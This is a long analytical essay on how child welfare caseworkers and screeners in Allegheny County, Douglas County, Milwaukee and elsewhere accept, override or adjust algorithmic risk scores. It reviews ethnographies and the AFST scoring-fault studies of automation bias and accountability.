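Workers often guessed the score before someone read it out. In one exchange, a worker guessed 8, and a colleague replied that this was fair but the score was 15. The group treated the tool's score, rather than the worker's guess, as the number that needed explaining. Someone asked whether the family had much history. It didn't have a lot, and the worker stuck with 8.

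The teams talked most about scores that contradicted their expectations, and they usually looked for faults in the model instead of reconsidering the referral. They often attributed the score to the family's history, arguing that a family with a long record would score high even if the new report was minor, and that a family with no record would score low even if a child was in danger. One team screened out a referral that had scored 19, reasoning that the earlier reports and the parents' substance use were in the past and that the agency had already investigated them.

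Workers also pointed to details that the model lacked. In a case of suspected neglect, which also scored 19, a caseworker responded to the allegations by saying that nothing suggested the boy was malnourished, that he had soap to wash with, even if the pieces were small, and that he had eventually got home from school that day. The team screened this referral out too. In four other cases, teams justified screening out by noting that a social worker was already in touch with the family or that the parents had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor.

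These reasons vary in quality. The caseworker who mentioned the soap used information from the current report, which the score did not reflect. The argument that the agency had already investigated the family's past is weaker, because closed reports can still help predict removal. When Vaithianathan and colleagues scored old Douglas County referrals, they found that staff had screened out over 40 percent of the children who would have scored 20. Of those children, 27 percent came back in a new referral and entered care within two years. Teams that discount a score of 20 will therefore usually be right that the child won't be removed, but they will be wrong fairly often.

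Some explanations were also wrong about how the model worked. Workers could see parents' court records and assumed that the model used them, but it didn't. One caseworker thought a score was low because the only past record was a single drink-driving charge, which the model could not have counted. Another team attributed a high score to "the alcohol" after reading a report about parents who had been sober for two weeks. The model did not use the allegations in that report, so alcohol could have raised the score only through earlier records.

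Explaining a decision to colleagues does little to catch such errors when the colleagues understand the model no better. Someone in the room could usually say what a score meant, but the county had not trained caseworkers in the technical details. Some admitted that they had not read the training materials, and one compared them to academic papers, where graduate students read only the beginning and the end. A team can make a sound decision about a child while being wrong about why the score is high, but its explanation is then not evidence that it was right to set the score aside.

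### The two decisions that changed

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a team's decision. In the first, the team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. After the team saw a score of 16, one caseworker said the child's cuts kept them "on the fence". A colleague suggested the cuts might have come from scratching. The caseworker answered that the report hadn't ruled out abuse, and the team changed its decision.

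The second case involved an allegation of sexual abuse. The team had screened it out because the child already had another open referral. When the score came back as 20, a caseworker said, "I don't feel comfortable", and added that somebody needed to talk to the family. The team messaged the colleagues reviewing the open referral and proposed combining the two referrals into one investigation.

In both cases the score seems to have given a caseworker a reason to voice a doubt, and the argument that followed was about the child. The caseworker in the first case did not ask the team to investigate simply because of the score. Both can reasonably be counted as the teams' own decisions, although the teams might have decided differently without the score. The researchers report no case in which a low score persuaded a team to drop an investigation, so in the reported cases scores changed decisions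 only toward more caution.

It is unclear whether two changes is few, because the researchers do not report how often a team wanted to screen out a referral and then saw a high score. High scores were probably scarce, because the developers had set the cut-offs using families from across greater Denver, and Douglas County's families were typically at lower risk.

The regression found no significant association between scores and decisions. This is weak evidence that scores rarely led teams to reconsider, though the researchers take it as confirmation. The estimate is imprecise enough to fit a wide range of patterns, including one in which the odds of screening in are about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. Even an association wouldn't show that scores influenced decisions, because a team that never saw them could still screen in more high-scoring families if it gave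 similar weight to their history.

Scores may have an effect elsewhere even if they rarely change minds in one county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a field experiment in Colorado, found that giving workers access to a tool halved disparities in child harm.

### No objection to the tool itself

A team can reject a score without objecting to the tool. Eiermann and colleagues looked for the principled resistance that others have found among police and court staff, who sometimes delay or discourage the use of tools that threaten their autonomy. They found none in these teams, which consulted the score at the required point, and nobody seemed to see it as a threat to their professional authority. The researchers suggest this may be because the tool was new, or because child welfare workers tend to have short careers and a weaker position than judges.

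A simpler explanation is that the rules gave the teams little to resist. The teams decided before seeing the score, the score set no default, and they could disagree with it without filling in an extra form. The Allegheny workers who resented the AFST mostly complained about things the Douglas County teams did not have, such as mandatory screen-ins and monthly discussions of the override rate.

Staff had also welcomed the tool in mock meetings that Vaithianathan and colleagues ran about three months before the launch. They strongly agreed that scores helped them consider a family's history and think more critically, and several times a participant said they would have thought differently without the score. In the real meetings, few people said anything similar, and one caseworker who was surprised by a score said that, for the most part, "it doesn't change what I think". The scores naturally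 got more attention in the mock meetings, because everyone was there to discuss the tool and the researchers had deliberately included some referrals where the past decision and the score conflicted.

The only sign of pressure in the transcripts comes from one reported discussion, in which team members worried that a supervisor would overturn their screen-out at the second review "because of the score". The county planned for the intake manager and an administrator to review referrals that a team wanted to screen out despite a high score. A team was free to disagree with the tool, but it might still have to convince managers who had seen the same score. The Allegheny supervisor who believed that someone was watching had a similar worry.

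### Giving reasons to colleagues

Some Allegheny supervisors doubted that anyone read the reasons they typed for an override. A RED team member gives reasons aloud to at least two people who have the same information, can object at once, and have to agree before the team can decide. If a justification requirement is meant to make workers think before they depart from a score, a meeting may serve that purpose better than a text box. A meeting also removes the incentive to go along with the score to avoid typing.

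An override in Allegheny leaves written reasons in the file, but a team's discussion of the soap and the walk home from school is lost unless someone records it. The researchers have this discussion only because a camera recorded the meeting. Workers may speak more honestly when they aren't writing for a file, but people outside the meeting then have a harder time holding them to what they said.

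No caseworker can depart from a score by herself, because the team has to reach a consensus and a supervisor has to approve the decision. A caseworker who thinks a score of 19 is too high can test that view on her colleagues, and she won't face the consequences alone if they agree and turn out to be wrong. Sharing the decision could make her more willing to use her own judgement, but it could also let her feel that the decision wasn't hers.

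The transcripts contain hints of both. One caseworker said "we would assign it" about a child whose mother had injured them, which is how someone might speak about a decision that belongs to the group. The caseworker who was uncomfortable with the score of 20 spoke as an individual and got the team to act, which looks more like a strengthened sense of responsibility. But the same caseworker said "somebody" needed to talk to the family. People choose such words out of habit, so they are weak evidence of what anyone felt.

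In the transcripts, teams reasoned together and treated the decision as theirs rather than the tool's. It is unclear from the transcripts whether any particular member felt answerable for it. Caseworkers may have thought that they were advising and the supervisor decided, while the supervisor may have thought she was approving what the team wanted. To find out, a researcher would have to ask each member separately, after the meeting, whose decision it was and who would answer for a mistake.

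Two other features of the process could weaken team members' sense of responsibility. Because the teams change daily, the people who screened out a family on Monday may not be there when someone reports it again on Thursday. The county also tried not to assign an investigation to a caseworker who had been on the team for that referral. This helped keep the score from influencing the investigation, but it also made team members less likely to see firsthand whether they had been right.

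### The two-agency case study

Interviews can address these questions more directly than transcripts. Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) studied two county agencies in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, presented at the annual conference of the Society for Social Work and Research. They held 26 interviews with caseworkers, supervisors and leaders, observed staff using the tools on seven occasions and reviewed 21 practice documents. They then checked their initial findings in 11 focus groups with 39 people, including some who had developed or evaluated the tools.

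The process Farley and colleagues describe resembles the one in Douglas County, where a supervisor opened the score during a team meeting and the team compared it with the referral and the family's history, then made a decision that might or might not match the prediction. Farley and colleagues don't name the agencies, and one of them could be Douglas County, so the resemblance should not count as independent confirmation.

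Staff, and supervisors in particular, saw the tool as a source of additional information and "accountability". Accountability could mean that someone has to explain why a score of 19 doesn't justify an investigation. It could also mean that a supervisor has something to point to if people later question the decision, which would protect her more than it would hold her to account. Supervisors have the most to gain in either case, since they approve the team's decisions.

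Participants also said they had a limited understanding of the tools and found them hard to use in group discussions. They reported that the scores sometimes didn't fit the content of the referral or the requirements of the law. The legal mismatch matters for ownership of the decision because it lets a team reject a score without relying on its own judgement of the risk. If the allegations don't meet the legal standard for an investigation, the team can close the referral without claiming that its assessment is more accurate than the score.

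*Implementing Algorithmic Decision-Making Tools in Child Welfare Systems* (Gibbs, Loper and colleagues, 2024), published late that year in the *Journal of Technology in Human Services*, appears to be the full version of this study. Its six authors include all four conference presenters, and it also covers two county agencies. The article adds that differences between staff roles and how people communicate within an agency affected how useful practitioners found the tools.

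Gibbs and colleagues base their analysis partly on the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory that people's adoption of a technology depends on how useful and easy to use they find it. They assume that a tool must be used consistently to be effective. This approach is sensible for studying adoption but less suited to studying ownership. A team that looks at every score and rejects many of them for good reasons has adopted the tool, and its members may feel more responsible for their decisions than members of a team that finds the scores useful and follows them.

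### What people may not say on camera

The Douglas County workers knew they were being recorded. One asked whether the meeting was part of the research, and a colleague replied, "this is why they're watching us". Eiermann and colleagues think the workers probably didn't censor themselves, because they chatted freely about their personal interests and didn't know what the researchers wanted to find out. That is somewhat reassuring, but a worker who chats freely on camera may still not admit that she wants to follow the score because she has six more referrals to get through. If the cameras had an effect, they probably made teams deliberate more carefully and defend their own judgement more firmly than usual.

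A transcript also records only what people say. A caseworker who disagrees with the supervisor may keep quiet, and the discussion will look like a consensus. The researchers could tell speakers apart within a meeting, by their clothes for example, but could not follow them from one meeting to the next, so they couldn't see whether the same people usually deferred.

Scores may also have influenced decisions before anyone saw them. Workers were confident that a family with 29 earlier reports would score high. A team that expected a 20 might have leaned towards an investigation, perhaps to avoid explaining a screen-out to a manager. The 20 would then have seemed to confirm a decision the team had reached independently. The score may therefore have influenced more decisions than the two that teams changed after seeing it.

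The recordings date from the tool's early days, when workers still thought of it as experimental. The county has since updated the model, and its teams moved to online meetings during the pandemic. Under their agreement with the county, the researchers cannot share the transcripts and must destroy the data when the agreement ends, so other researchers will not be able to search the discussions for evidence of who felt responsible.

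## Ethnographies of caseworkers who must use scoring tools

Hotline staff in Allegheny County and Douglas County see a score that a computer calculates from official records. Many caseworkers who investigate families or manage open cases produce a score themselves by filling in a structured scoring form. Because they answer every item, they can change the result without requesting an override. They could therefore still be making the decision and using the form only to document it. But if they must follow the result, they may no longer be making the decision, only supplying the answers that determine it.

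How much a caseworker can change the score depends on the form's items. *All Unhappy Families* (Bosk, 2015) describes a risk assessment form that asks how many earlier complaints there were about a parent, which is a matter of record, but also asks for opinions, such as whether the parent can put the child's needs ahead of her own. One worker struggled with that question because a mother had failed to control her drinking one night but was saying all the right things two days later. Another worker, assessing a parent who had tested positive for drugs and then negative, answered that there was no drug problem but wondered whether her supervisor would agree. Both workers were trying to be accurate, and another could reasonably have answered differently.

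The Allegheny screeners who reran the AFST with a relative left out had a little control over the score, but they couldn't make the model disregard an old conviction that no longer mattered. The Douglas County teams that Eiermann and colleagues studied could only dispute a score they thought was wrong.

### Four tools at a Milwaukee agency

*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed account of caseworkers' forms. It is a study of an agency that looks after foster children under a contract with the state of Wisconsin. According to Saxena's dissertation summary, *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (2022), the agency is in Milwaukee. It served about 900 families and 1,300 children during the study, which ran from August 2019 to March 2020. Saxena sat in on 55 team meetings and interviewed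 20 staff.

Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, report two years of fieldwork in the same child welfare system, with 80 meetings and 20 interviews. The interviewees' job titles and years of experience match those in the earlier paper. The two papers seem to use the same interviews, so it is safer to treat them as one study.

Only two of the 20 interviewees were case managers, the caseworkers who deal with families directly. Eight were supervisors and five were consultants who worked on finding children permanent homes. The researchers chose experienced staff because most case managers leave within two years. Their study is better evidence of how senior staff think the forms affect caseworkers than of how new caseworkers feel when they fill them in.

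| Tool | What staff enter | What depends on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) | Ratings of a child's needs and recent behaviour | Foster parents' pay, mental health services and the level of foster care |
| Anti Sex-Trafficking Response Tool | Warning signs of trafficking | Whether the case must go to a specialist team |
| Legal Permanency Status tool | A rating of the child's current placement | Records of the agency's performance |
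| Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei) | The team's ratings of the child and caregivers in seven areas | The team's own plans for the family |

The state required the first three tools. The agency designed 7ei itself and used it in all 55 meetings of the first study. Staff thought of all four as assessments and did not readily recognise that parts of them were automated.

### A form that sets foster parents' pay

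CANS has 104 items. Its designers meant it to help the people around a child discuss her needs and plan her care. The state also uses the answers to recommend mental health services, to choose among five levels of foster care and to calculate what it pays the foster parents. Caseworkers complete the form within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months. They should interview teachers and others who know the child, but those with heavy caseloads often speak only to the foster parents.

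Foster parents are paid more when CANS records greater needs in the child. If they help a child recover, their pay can therefore fall at the next assessment, which one supervisor described as punishing them. When foster parents objected to the rate, caseworkers changed the scores until the form gave a higher rate. Good foster homes were scarce, and if a family gave up a child over money, the child would have to move again. Saxena and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 interviewees knew CANS as the "rate-setting tool". Half said that new caseworkers learned from their colleagues how to adjust it.

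Saxena and colleagues see these adjustments as the only way caseworkers could regain control. The caseworker decided what was needed to keep the child in a stable home and filled in the form to get it. But supervisors also said that case managers were under pressure to score children higher. One described foster parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child and demanded the same for the next. A caseworker who gives in to such a demand has changed the form's result, but she may feel no more in control than if she had accepted the first one.

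Her control is also imprecise, because the same answers determine the payment, the services and the placement. If she exaggerates a boy's problems to raise his foster parents' pay, he may also be sent to therapy. Saxena and Guha report that children were going to unnecessary services for this reason. Staff also changed scores when the form recommended a residential centre and none had room. They made the scores fit a group home or foster home, even one poorly equipped for the child.

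Eighteen of the 20 interviewees said CANS left them little room for discretion, and about four in five said it conflicted with their professional expertise. The agency trained its staff to look for the trauma behind a child's behaviour, whereas CANS covers only behaviour in the past 30 days. One consultant described a child who became seriously ill every holiday season, so one of the foster parents had to leave work to provide full-time care. Staff knew the child well enough to expect this crisis, but the form had no place to record it, so they edited the scores in advance, making them inaccurate.

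A later reader of the file would not see what the caseworker knew. If she could override the payment and explain why, a manager could check her reasons. When she changes the answers instead, the file shows the child's condition as already worse than it is, and the payment seems to follow from the form. Her decision appears in the record as a result of CANS, which makes it harder for anyone to hold her to account or to learn from her knowledge.

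Not everyone at the agency regarded this as cheating. A programme director with 20 years' experience told Saxena and Guha, "I don't think we are gaming the algorithm". If they were, she argued, they would be gaming all policy. She saw CANS as policy, and thought staff were there to interpret it and bend it where families needed them to. Her view is close to Lipsky's account of discretion, and she claims ownership of the result fairly confidently. But she was a senior manager, and a new case manager who has just entered a false score may feel more exposed.

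Saxena and Guha argue that caseworkers lose discretion to tools like CANS but still have to take responsibility when the results harm families. They quote no caseworker saying this, so the claim is their interpretation of the agency's arrangements and doesn't establish whether caseworkers felt responsible.

### Trafficking referrals and placement ratings

Caseworkers also filled in the trafficking tool themselves, but they seem to have used that freedom much less. The tool lists warning signs for foster children over 10, such as unexplained money or clothes. If the team finds three signs from the "at-risk" list, or a single "high-risk" or "confirmed" sign, it must refer the child to specialists, who assign a new case manager. One case manager objected to this for a teenager with a long-term boyfriend. Colleagues who looked at the tool asked whether the boyfriend was her pimp. The case manager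 knew the girl, had taken time to win her trust and saw no need for a referral.

A caseworker could leave a box blank to keep a case like this. The researchers don't report anyone doing so, and a supervisor on the specialist team complained of an influx of unnecessary calls, which suggests that many caseworkers followed the rule. They may have worried more about the consequences of missing a real case of trafficking than about those of overpaying a foster parent. Workers can also learn from a tool even when they resent having to act on its result. Fourteen of the 20 interviewees said this one made caseworkers more aware of the signs of trafficking, and a supervisor with 19 years' experience recalled that nobody had thought about trafficking when she started.

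The permanency tool came closest to being mere paperwork, and staff could be indifferent to its rating because so little depended on it. They use it to rate a child's placement as good, fair or poor, but judges and district attorneys have most of the power over where the child will finally live. In 35 of 40 meetings, the team filled it in towards the end because it had to. One supervisor let the consultants "score it however they like". A consultant described placements that were rated "good" once a court had set a hearing date, although the child might wait another three years for a permanent home.

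### A tool that gives no answer

Staff were much more positive about 7ei, which was also mandatory. The team discusses a child's relationships, sense of identity, exposure to trauma and four other areas, scores each one and plans what to do. The scores don't produce a recommendation. The agency's leaders refused to combine them into a single number because they thought staff were more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to one figure.

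Seventeen of the 20 interviewees said that 7ei helped them develop their expertise. One case manager was glad to share responsibility for decisions with colleagues and objected only to a tool that gave instructions. The case manager said that 7ei guided their thinking "but doesn't tell me what to do". The Allegheny screener who wanted the AFST to feel more collaborative made a similar distinction.

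The comparison with CANS isn't entirely fair. The agency had designed 7ei around its own approach to trauma and trained staff in that approach, and the interviewees regularly attended the meetings where teams used 7ei. Agency leaders could also use the scores to check progress, and a downward trend could lead to a consultation with a clinical supervisor. Eleven interviewees complained that 7ei added to their workload. Still, the difference in attitudes suggests caseworkers can accept a compulsory form more easily when it leaves the conclusion to them.

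### Overrides that can only raise the risk

Bosk studied workers whose form did produce a conclusion. She interviewed 35 child protection workers from three offices in a state she calls State A, for more than 70 hours in total. They either investigated reports or supervised families afterwards. Her findings depend on workers' accounts rather than observation, but she asked them to go through the forms for particular cases, which is harder to do from general opinions.

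State A's law requires workers to use the Structured Decision Making forms. An investigator first decides whether the evidence supports the allegation. If it does, the score on the risk form largely determines what happens next. A high result puts the parent on a state register that bars her from jobs with children and from accompanying her own child on a school trip. The top result, "intensive", calls for petitioning a court to remove the children.

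State A workers can override the result to raise it, with a written justification and a supervisor's approval, but they have no formal way to lower it. In some circumstances, such as the death of a sibling from abuse by the same caregiver, they have to raise it to intensive. Bosk points out that the policy allows for the possibility that the form underestimates risk, but not that it overestimates it. The Children's Research Center, which promotes the model, says that the tools are not meant to make decisions for staff. In Allegheny County, unlike in State A, a supervisor writes down her reasons when she wants to close a high-scoring referral.

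The items that raise a score often leave workers little to interpret. The form adds points for having several children or young children, and for earlier complaints, including those that investigators found to be untrue. Workers told Bosk that separated parents and feuding neighbours made many of the false reports. One worker described a first-time case in which having four children, some with mental health problems, was enough to put a parent on the register. She told Bosk that "there's nothing you can do" in such situations.

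Another investigator, whom Bosk calls Casey, had to take a young mother of three to court. The mother had mental health problems, a violent partner and a baby with special needs, and had been known to child protection as a victim when she was a child. She was also going to counselling, accepting every service and trying to find a home of her own. Casey believed that whether a parent counted as a risk should depend on what she did rather than on what had happened to her. The form had items about the mother's circumstances but gave no credit for how she responded to them.

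In a third case, an investigator called Ashley felt bad about putting a mother on the register because of her partner's violence. When Bosk asked whether a less serious category was possible, Ashley said, "We don't make the decision, the computer does." This is unusually direct evidence that a worker can lose ownership of a decision even when she entered all the answers herself. Ashley could have lowered the result only by leaving out violence she knew about. A worker who wants to answer honestly may feel no more in control filling in the form than reading a score from a screen.

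Workers had one way to avoid acting on a score, which has no effect if an investigator finds that the evidence doesn't support the allegation. An investigator called Lauren visited a family after a report that the children had no food or clothing. She found plenty of both, but the family's history sent the score "through the roof". She closed the case without changing the score.

Lauren's finding was correct, but an investigator who has found minor neglect could take the same step because she thinks the register would be too harsh. Workers estimated that about half of the cases they closed in this way had high scores. Bosk suggests that some workers may be closing cases that need attention, to protect parents from the penalties. Her interviews don't establish how often this happens. A worker who does this keeps control of the outcome, but the family may lose help that the rules didn't let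 her offer without the penalty.

Bosk recommends letting workers lower scores as well as raise them, with a committee of supervisors, administrators and specialists reviewing the requests. Workers would also have to explain how each risk factor is relevant to the case. They would have more to write, but they could put on record disagreements that they now have to express through their answers on the tool or through the finding.

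### Deciding first and filling in the form afterwards

Eleven of Bosk's 35 workers said they decided a case first and completed the form at the end. One of them, Rob, said he could do the forms in his sleep and that nobody read them. He thought the real decision came from his written account and his discussions with supervisors. Jennifer admitted that she left even the safety assessment until she was ready to close a case, although policy required it at the start to establish whether the children were safe.

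These workers still had to get the right result, because the score determined the category of the case. They knew the form well enough to interpret its questions in ways that raised or lowered the total. Matt, another worker, described going back over his answers and deciding that something "might have been a problem, but it's not that big of a problem". He could do this with questions about behaviour, but not with the number of children. The form was a formality to him only in that it didn't shape his opinion. He adjusted his answers because the score still affected what happened to the family.

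Bosk cites Lyle and Graham (2000), who found that workers in Illinois inflated risk scores to get services for their clients. Workers in Milwaukee also usually changed scores to get something for a family. Matt's account involves the more basic claim that his own assessment of the family should decide the category.

Such accounts can be checked against written records. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared caseworkers' notes with their scores on the WARM risk assessment and found significant discrepancies. These would fit with workers reasoning in their notes and filling in scores to suit a decision, but haste or vague questions could also produce them.

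The best-known evidence from outside the United States comes from Queensland, Australia. In *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools*, Gillingham and Humphreys (2009) report an ethnographic study of how the state's child protection staff used four Structured Decision Making tools during intake and investigation. They found that staff did not use the tools as the designers had intended. In a separate paper on one of the tools, the Family Risk Evaluation Tool, Gillingham reports that it did not help practitioners make decisions and that they regarded it as "just another form to fill in".

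Gillingham concludes that because workers treated the tool as paperwork, it failed to direct help to the children who most needed it. This counts against the workers only if using the tool as intended would have identified those children better than they did. The workers Bosk studied said their own tool would not, because it couldn't separate moderate from high risk and penalised families for their past, but many of them had never had to follow it closely enough to find out whether they were right.

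### Which workers keep their own judgement

Gillingham and Humphreys also found that the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise, even though staff ignored the forms when making decisions. One possible explanation is that the tools affect new and experienced workers differently. Someone who learned to assess families before the forms were introduced can treat them as a chore, but a new worker may learn the items instead of learning how to assess a family. The subtitle of *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners* (2011), another paper from this line of research, is a question about whether agencies are "just breeding workers who are good at ticking boxes".

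Bosk's interviews fit this explanation. The workers who adjusted the form to match a decision tended to have more than eight years' experience. Less experienced workers more often said that they relied on the form and "did not make decisions". *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found a similar pattern in hotline records, where less experienced staff followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made decisions before the tool existed.

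Bosk found that workers' accounts differed by race and gender as well as experience. White men were more likely to describe themselves as free to decide, while African American workers and women were more likely to say that they had to follow the form. She attributes this to differences in social power. A white man with ten years in the job may expect his supervisor to back him if someone questions his answers, and a new Black colleague may not. The explanation is plausible, but the sample included only six white men and eight African American women, and Jennifer, who ignored the form as freely as Rob did, is a white woman.

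Workers' accounts of their role also differed from what they did. When Bosk went through their cases with them, she found that all used some discretion, including those who said they made no decisions. Some may have described themselves as bound by the form because it was safer than admitting to a choice, or because they didn't count interpreting a question as deciding. The Allegheny screener who changed a recommendation after saying that scores never affected them had instead overstated their independence. In both cases, the worker's sense of ownership didn't match their actual influence on the result.

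Managers also affect how much authority a form has. Rob usually filled in the form without paying attention, and could remember relying on its score only once. That time, he was unsure which of two categories a case belonged in, and his supervisor told him to complete the form thoroughly and "see what it spits out".

Bosk and Feely (2020), in *The goldilocks problem*, compared the policies of two states that used the same kind of risk assessment. They argue that differences in how workers used it came from the tool and the policies around it rather than from the individual workers. The tool combines statistical prediction with a professional's reading of the particular family, and gives little guidance on what to do when the two conflict. A state can settle the conflict in favour of the score, as State A does by forbidding workers to lower it. If the state has no rule, the result may depend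 on which worker fills in the form and how confident she is.

This suggests another way to read Bosk's earlier findings about race, gender and experience. Confidence may matter most where the rules are rigid and workers can use their judgement only unofficially. Rob and Matt could do so because they knew the form well and expected no trouble. A newer worker with the same doubts about a score might follow it, because the only alternative was to change an answer and hope that nobody asked why.

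## What decision records show about overrides

Bosk checked workers' accounts of their discretion by going through individual cases with them. Researchers can make a similar check using a hotline's database. For each referral, Allegheny County stores the score, the allegations, the screening outcome, and the identities of the screener and supervisor. Kawakami and colleagues watched staff make 21 scored decisions, but researchers using the database can analyse tens of thousands and see how often staff departed from the score.

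These records contain the final decision but not how anyone felt about it. That decision combines a screener's recommendation with a supervisor's ruling. Several of the studies below attribute overrides to "call workers," although a supervisor had to approve each one.

### A fault in the displayed score

The most informative records come from a technical fault. For more than a year after the AFST went live, the software fed the model some wrong inputs, so staff often saw a different score from the one it should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study whether staff followed wrong scores, an experiment that would have been unethical to run deliberately.

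The main problem was that some database queries wrongly returned zero. A mother with four earlier referrals, for example, could enter the model with none. As a result, displayed scores were more often too low than too high. A smaller source of error was that people's roles sometimes changed, for instance when staff named a different alleged perpetrator after running the tool. Screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could still look up the correct information in the databases. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* dates the repair to February 2019, whereas Cheng and colleagues treat the displayed scores as correct after December 2017.

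De-Arteaga and colleagues compared each displayed score with a corrected score that the model later produced from the right inputs. Their sample of 11,802 referrals excluded those that the law required the county to investigate, those about families already under investigation, and those without a score.

Staff did not simply follow the displayed score, which would have meant screening in referrals with the same score at the same rate, whether or not that score was correct. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then accepted more than half of the first group for services, meaning that they opened a child welfare case, but only 15 percent of the second. For 100 referrals of each kind, these rates give the following numbers.

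| | Displayed score too low | Displayed score correct or too high |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals showing 11 to 15 | 100 | 100 |
| Staff screen in | About 60 | About 30 |
| Investigators accept for services | More than 30 | 4 or 5 |

A unit that relied only on the displayed score would have treated all 200 referrals alike. The last row suggests that staff were right to distinguish between them. Investigators never see the score, so their decisions are a partly independent check on the screeners' decisions, although they may have been reacting to the same family history as the screeners.

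It is less clear that staff recognised the scores as wrong. A zero is an error only if the true value is not zero, so the fault mainly affected families with records. A screener who opened the file would have found a long history and might have recommended an investigation for that reason, without noticing anything odd about the score. Even so, the result is strong evidence that staff used information other than the score. One screener had told Hornby Zeller Associates that the score stood for the records behind it. If everyone had treated the score that way, staff would have closed far more of the referrals whose score was too low.

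Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. Across most of the score range, they screened in these referrals about as often as correctly scored ones. The exception was the highest scores, some of which triggered a mandatory screen-in flag. Staff screened in 66 percent of all referrals that displayed this flag, compared with 57 percent of those that displayed it by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared decisions before and after the launch. Staff had screened in 58 percent of the referrals that would have qualified for the flag, and this rose to 71 percent after the launch. The overall screen-in rate stayed around 45 percent, so staff were investigating different families rather than more of them. The share of investigations that ended without services fell from 63 to 56 percent.

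The researchers attribute the sudden rise to the tool because they saw no other policy change at the time. But the county also changed its field-screen rules and the screeners' role then, so the score may not account for all of the rise.

### Forty-one wrong flags

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalysed the fault in a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, and partly revised the conclusion. They used a regression that adjusted for month, screener and allegation type. They also published counts for 10,946 referrals received after the launch, which show how often the mandatory flag was wrong.

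| | Flag displayed | No flag displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected score qualified for the flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Corrected score did not qualify | 41 | 8,056 |

Only 41 referrals displayed the flag by mistake. The first paper used a slightly different sample, but if its number of wrong flags was similar, 57 percent would be about 23 referrals and 66 percent would be about 27. The apparent ability of staff to spot wrong flags is therefore based on a difference of about four referrals, which could easily be chance. The finding about scores that were too low is much more reliable because it is based on more than 5,800 referrals.

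The revised conclusion is that staff showed a slight tendency towards automation bias when they saw the flag, meaning that they followed the computer's recommendation despite available evidence that it was wrong. Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, where staff miss a case because the system didn't flag it, or errors of commission, where they act on a wrong flag. Fogliato and colleagues found strong evidence that staff avoided errors of omission, but also signs that the flag led to some errors of commission.

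The regression estimates imply that the odds of being screened in were about 2.4 times as high for referrals with a wrong flag as for comparable referrals without one. With so few cases, the result did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Investigations that followed a wrong flag also seemed less likely to lead to services or a reopened case, which suggests that staff may have investigated some families unnecessarily.

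This finding is compatible with the first paper's because the two papers make different comparisons. The first compared wrong flags with flags in general, and the second compared wrongly flagged referrals with similar referrals that had no flag. Suppose that supervisors would close 60 of 100 minor referrals if none were flagged, but only 43 if all were wrongly flagged. They would then reject 43 percent of wrong flags, which is more than the 34 percent of all flags that they rejected, but the wrong flags would still cause 17 unnecessary investigations. The database would contain the same entry for each of those 17 cases, whether the supervisor was persuaded by the flag, was short of time or wanted to avoid writing a justification.

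The mandatory flag was missing from 1,958 referrals that qualified for it. Staff therefore saw it on 932 referrals, or about one in twelve, when about one in four qualified. For much of the time Version 1 was in use, the default applied to far fewer decisions than the written rules imply.

Staff screened in qualifying referrals at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that most of these referrals still had fairly high displayed scores, and that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general. If so, the flag may have contributed little to the rise in investigations of qualifying referrals. This is uncertain because the fault did not remove flags at random, and families who lost one may have been in more serious trouble than the displayed score indicated.

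### Newer and more experienced screeners

Staff could compensate for wrong scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether this was because many of them had learned the job without a score. If so, the ability might disappear as those workers left. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* tested this idea and found no clear support for it.

The study covers 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. The 11 senior screeners had each handled at least 300 referrals before the launch and 300 after it. The 16 junior screeners had started after the launch and each handled at least 300. The remaining 49 screeners, labeled "temps" in the study, handled a quarter of the referrals. The average displayed score was about 13 in all three groups, so senior screeners were not getting higher-scoring cases than the others.

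When a score was too low, staff in every group were more likely to screen in the referral than expected from its score. Among referrals without a mandatory flag, the increase was 14 percentage points for senior screeners, 15 for junior screeners and 14 for temps, after adjustment for referral details. Newer staff seem to have read the records and allegations carefully enough to reach similar results.

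Junior screeners' decisions followed the displayed score more closely than senior screeners' did. Each extra point on the score was associated with a rise in the chance of a screen-in of about 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 for senior screeners. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, this adds up to about 21 percentage points for a junior screener and 15 for a senior one. The difference is small but fairly stable across the study's models.

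Seniority made a larger difference to how often staff investigated. Among referrals with the same score and similar allegations, the model predicts that those handled by a senior screener were about 10 percentage points more likely to be investigated at the bottom of the scale, and 4 points more likely at the top. A family's chance of being investigated therefore still depended on which screener handled the referral, which the county had hoped the tool would reduce. Supervisors sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, so part of this gap may reflect differences between cases that the data don't capture.

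New screeners follow the score more, which may mean that they feel less ownership of their decisions. This would fit with Bosk's interviews, in which less experienced workers more often described themselves as relying on the form. But a new screener may have learned from the scores what a risky family history looks like, and now reach similar conclusions by herself. Supervisors may also be slower to reject a score when a new colleague recommends doing so. The temps complicate the matter because their decisions followed the score about as loosely as those of senior staff, though many had much less experience.

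### Workers' decisions compared with the score alone

Disagreement with the score can also affect groups of families differently. Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy based on the AFST score alone. Under that policy, the county would investigate every referral with a corrected score of 15 or more and close the rest.

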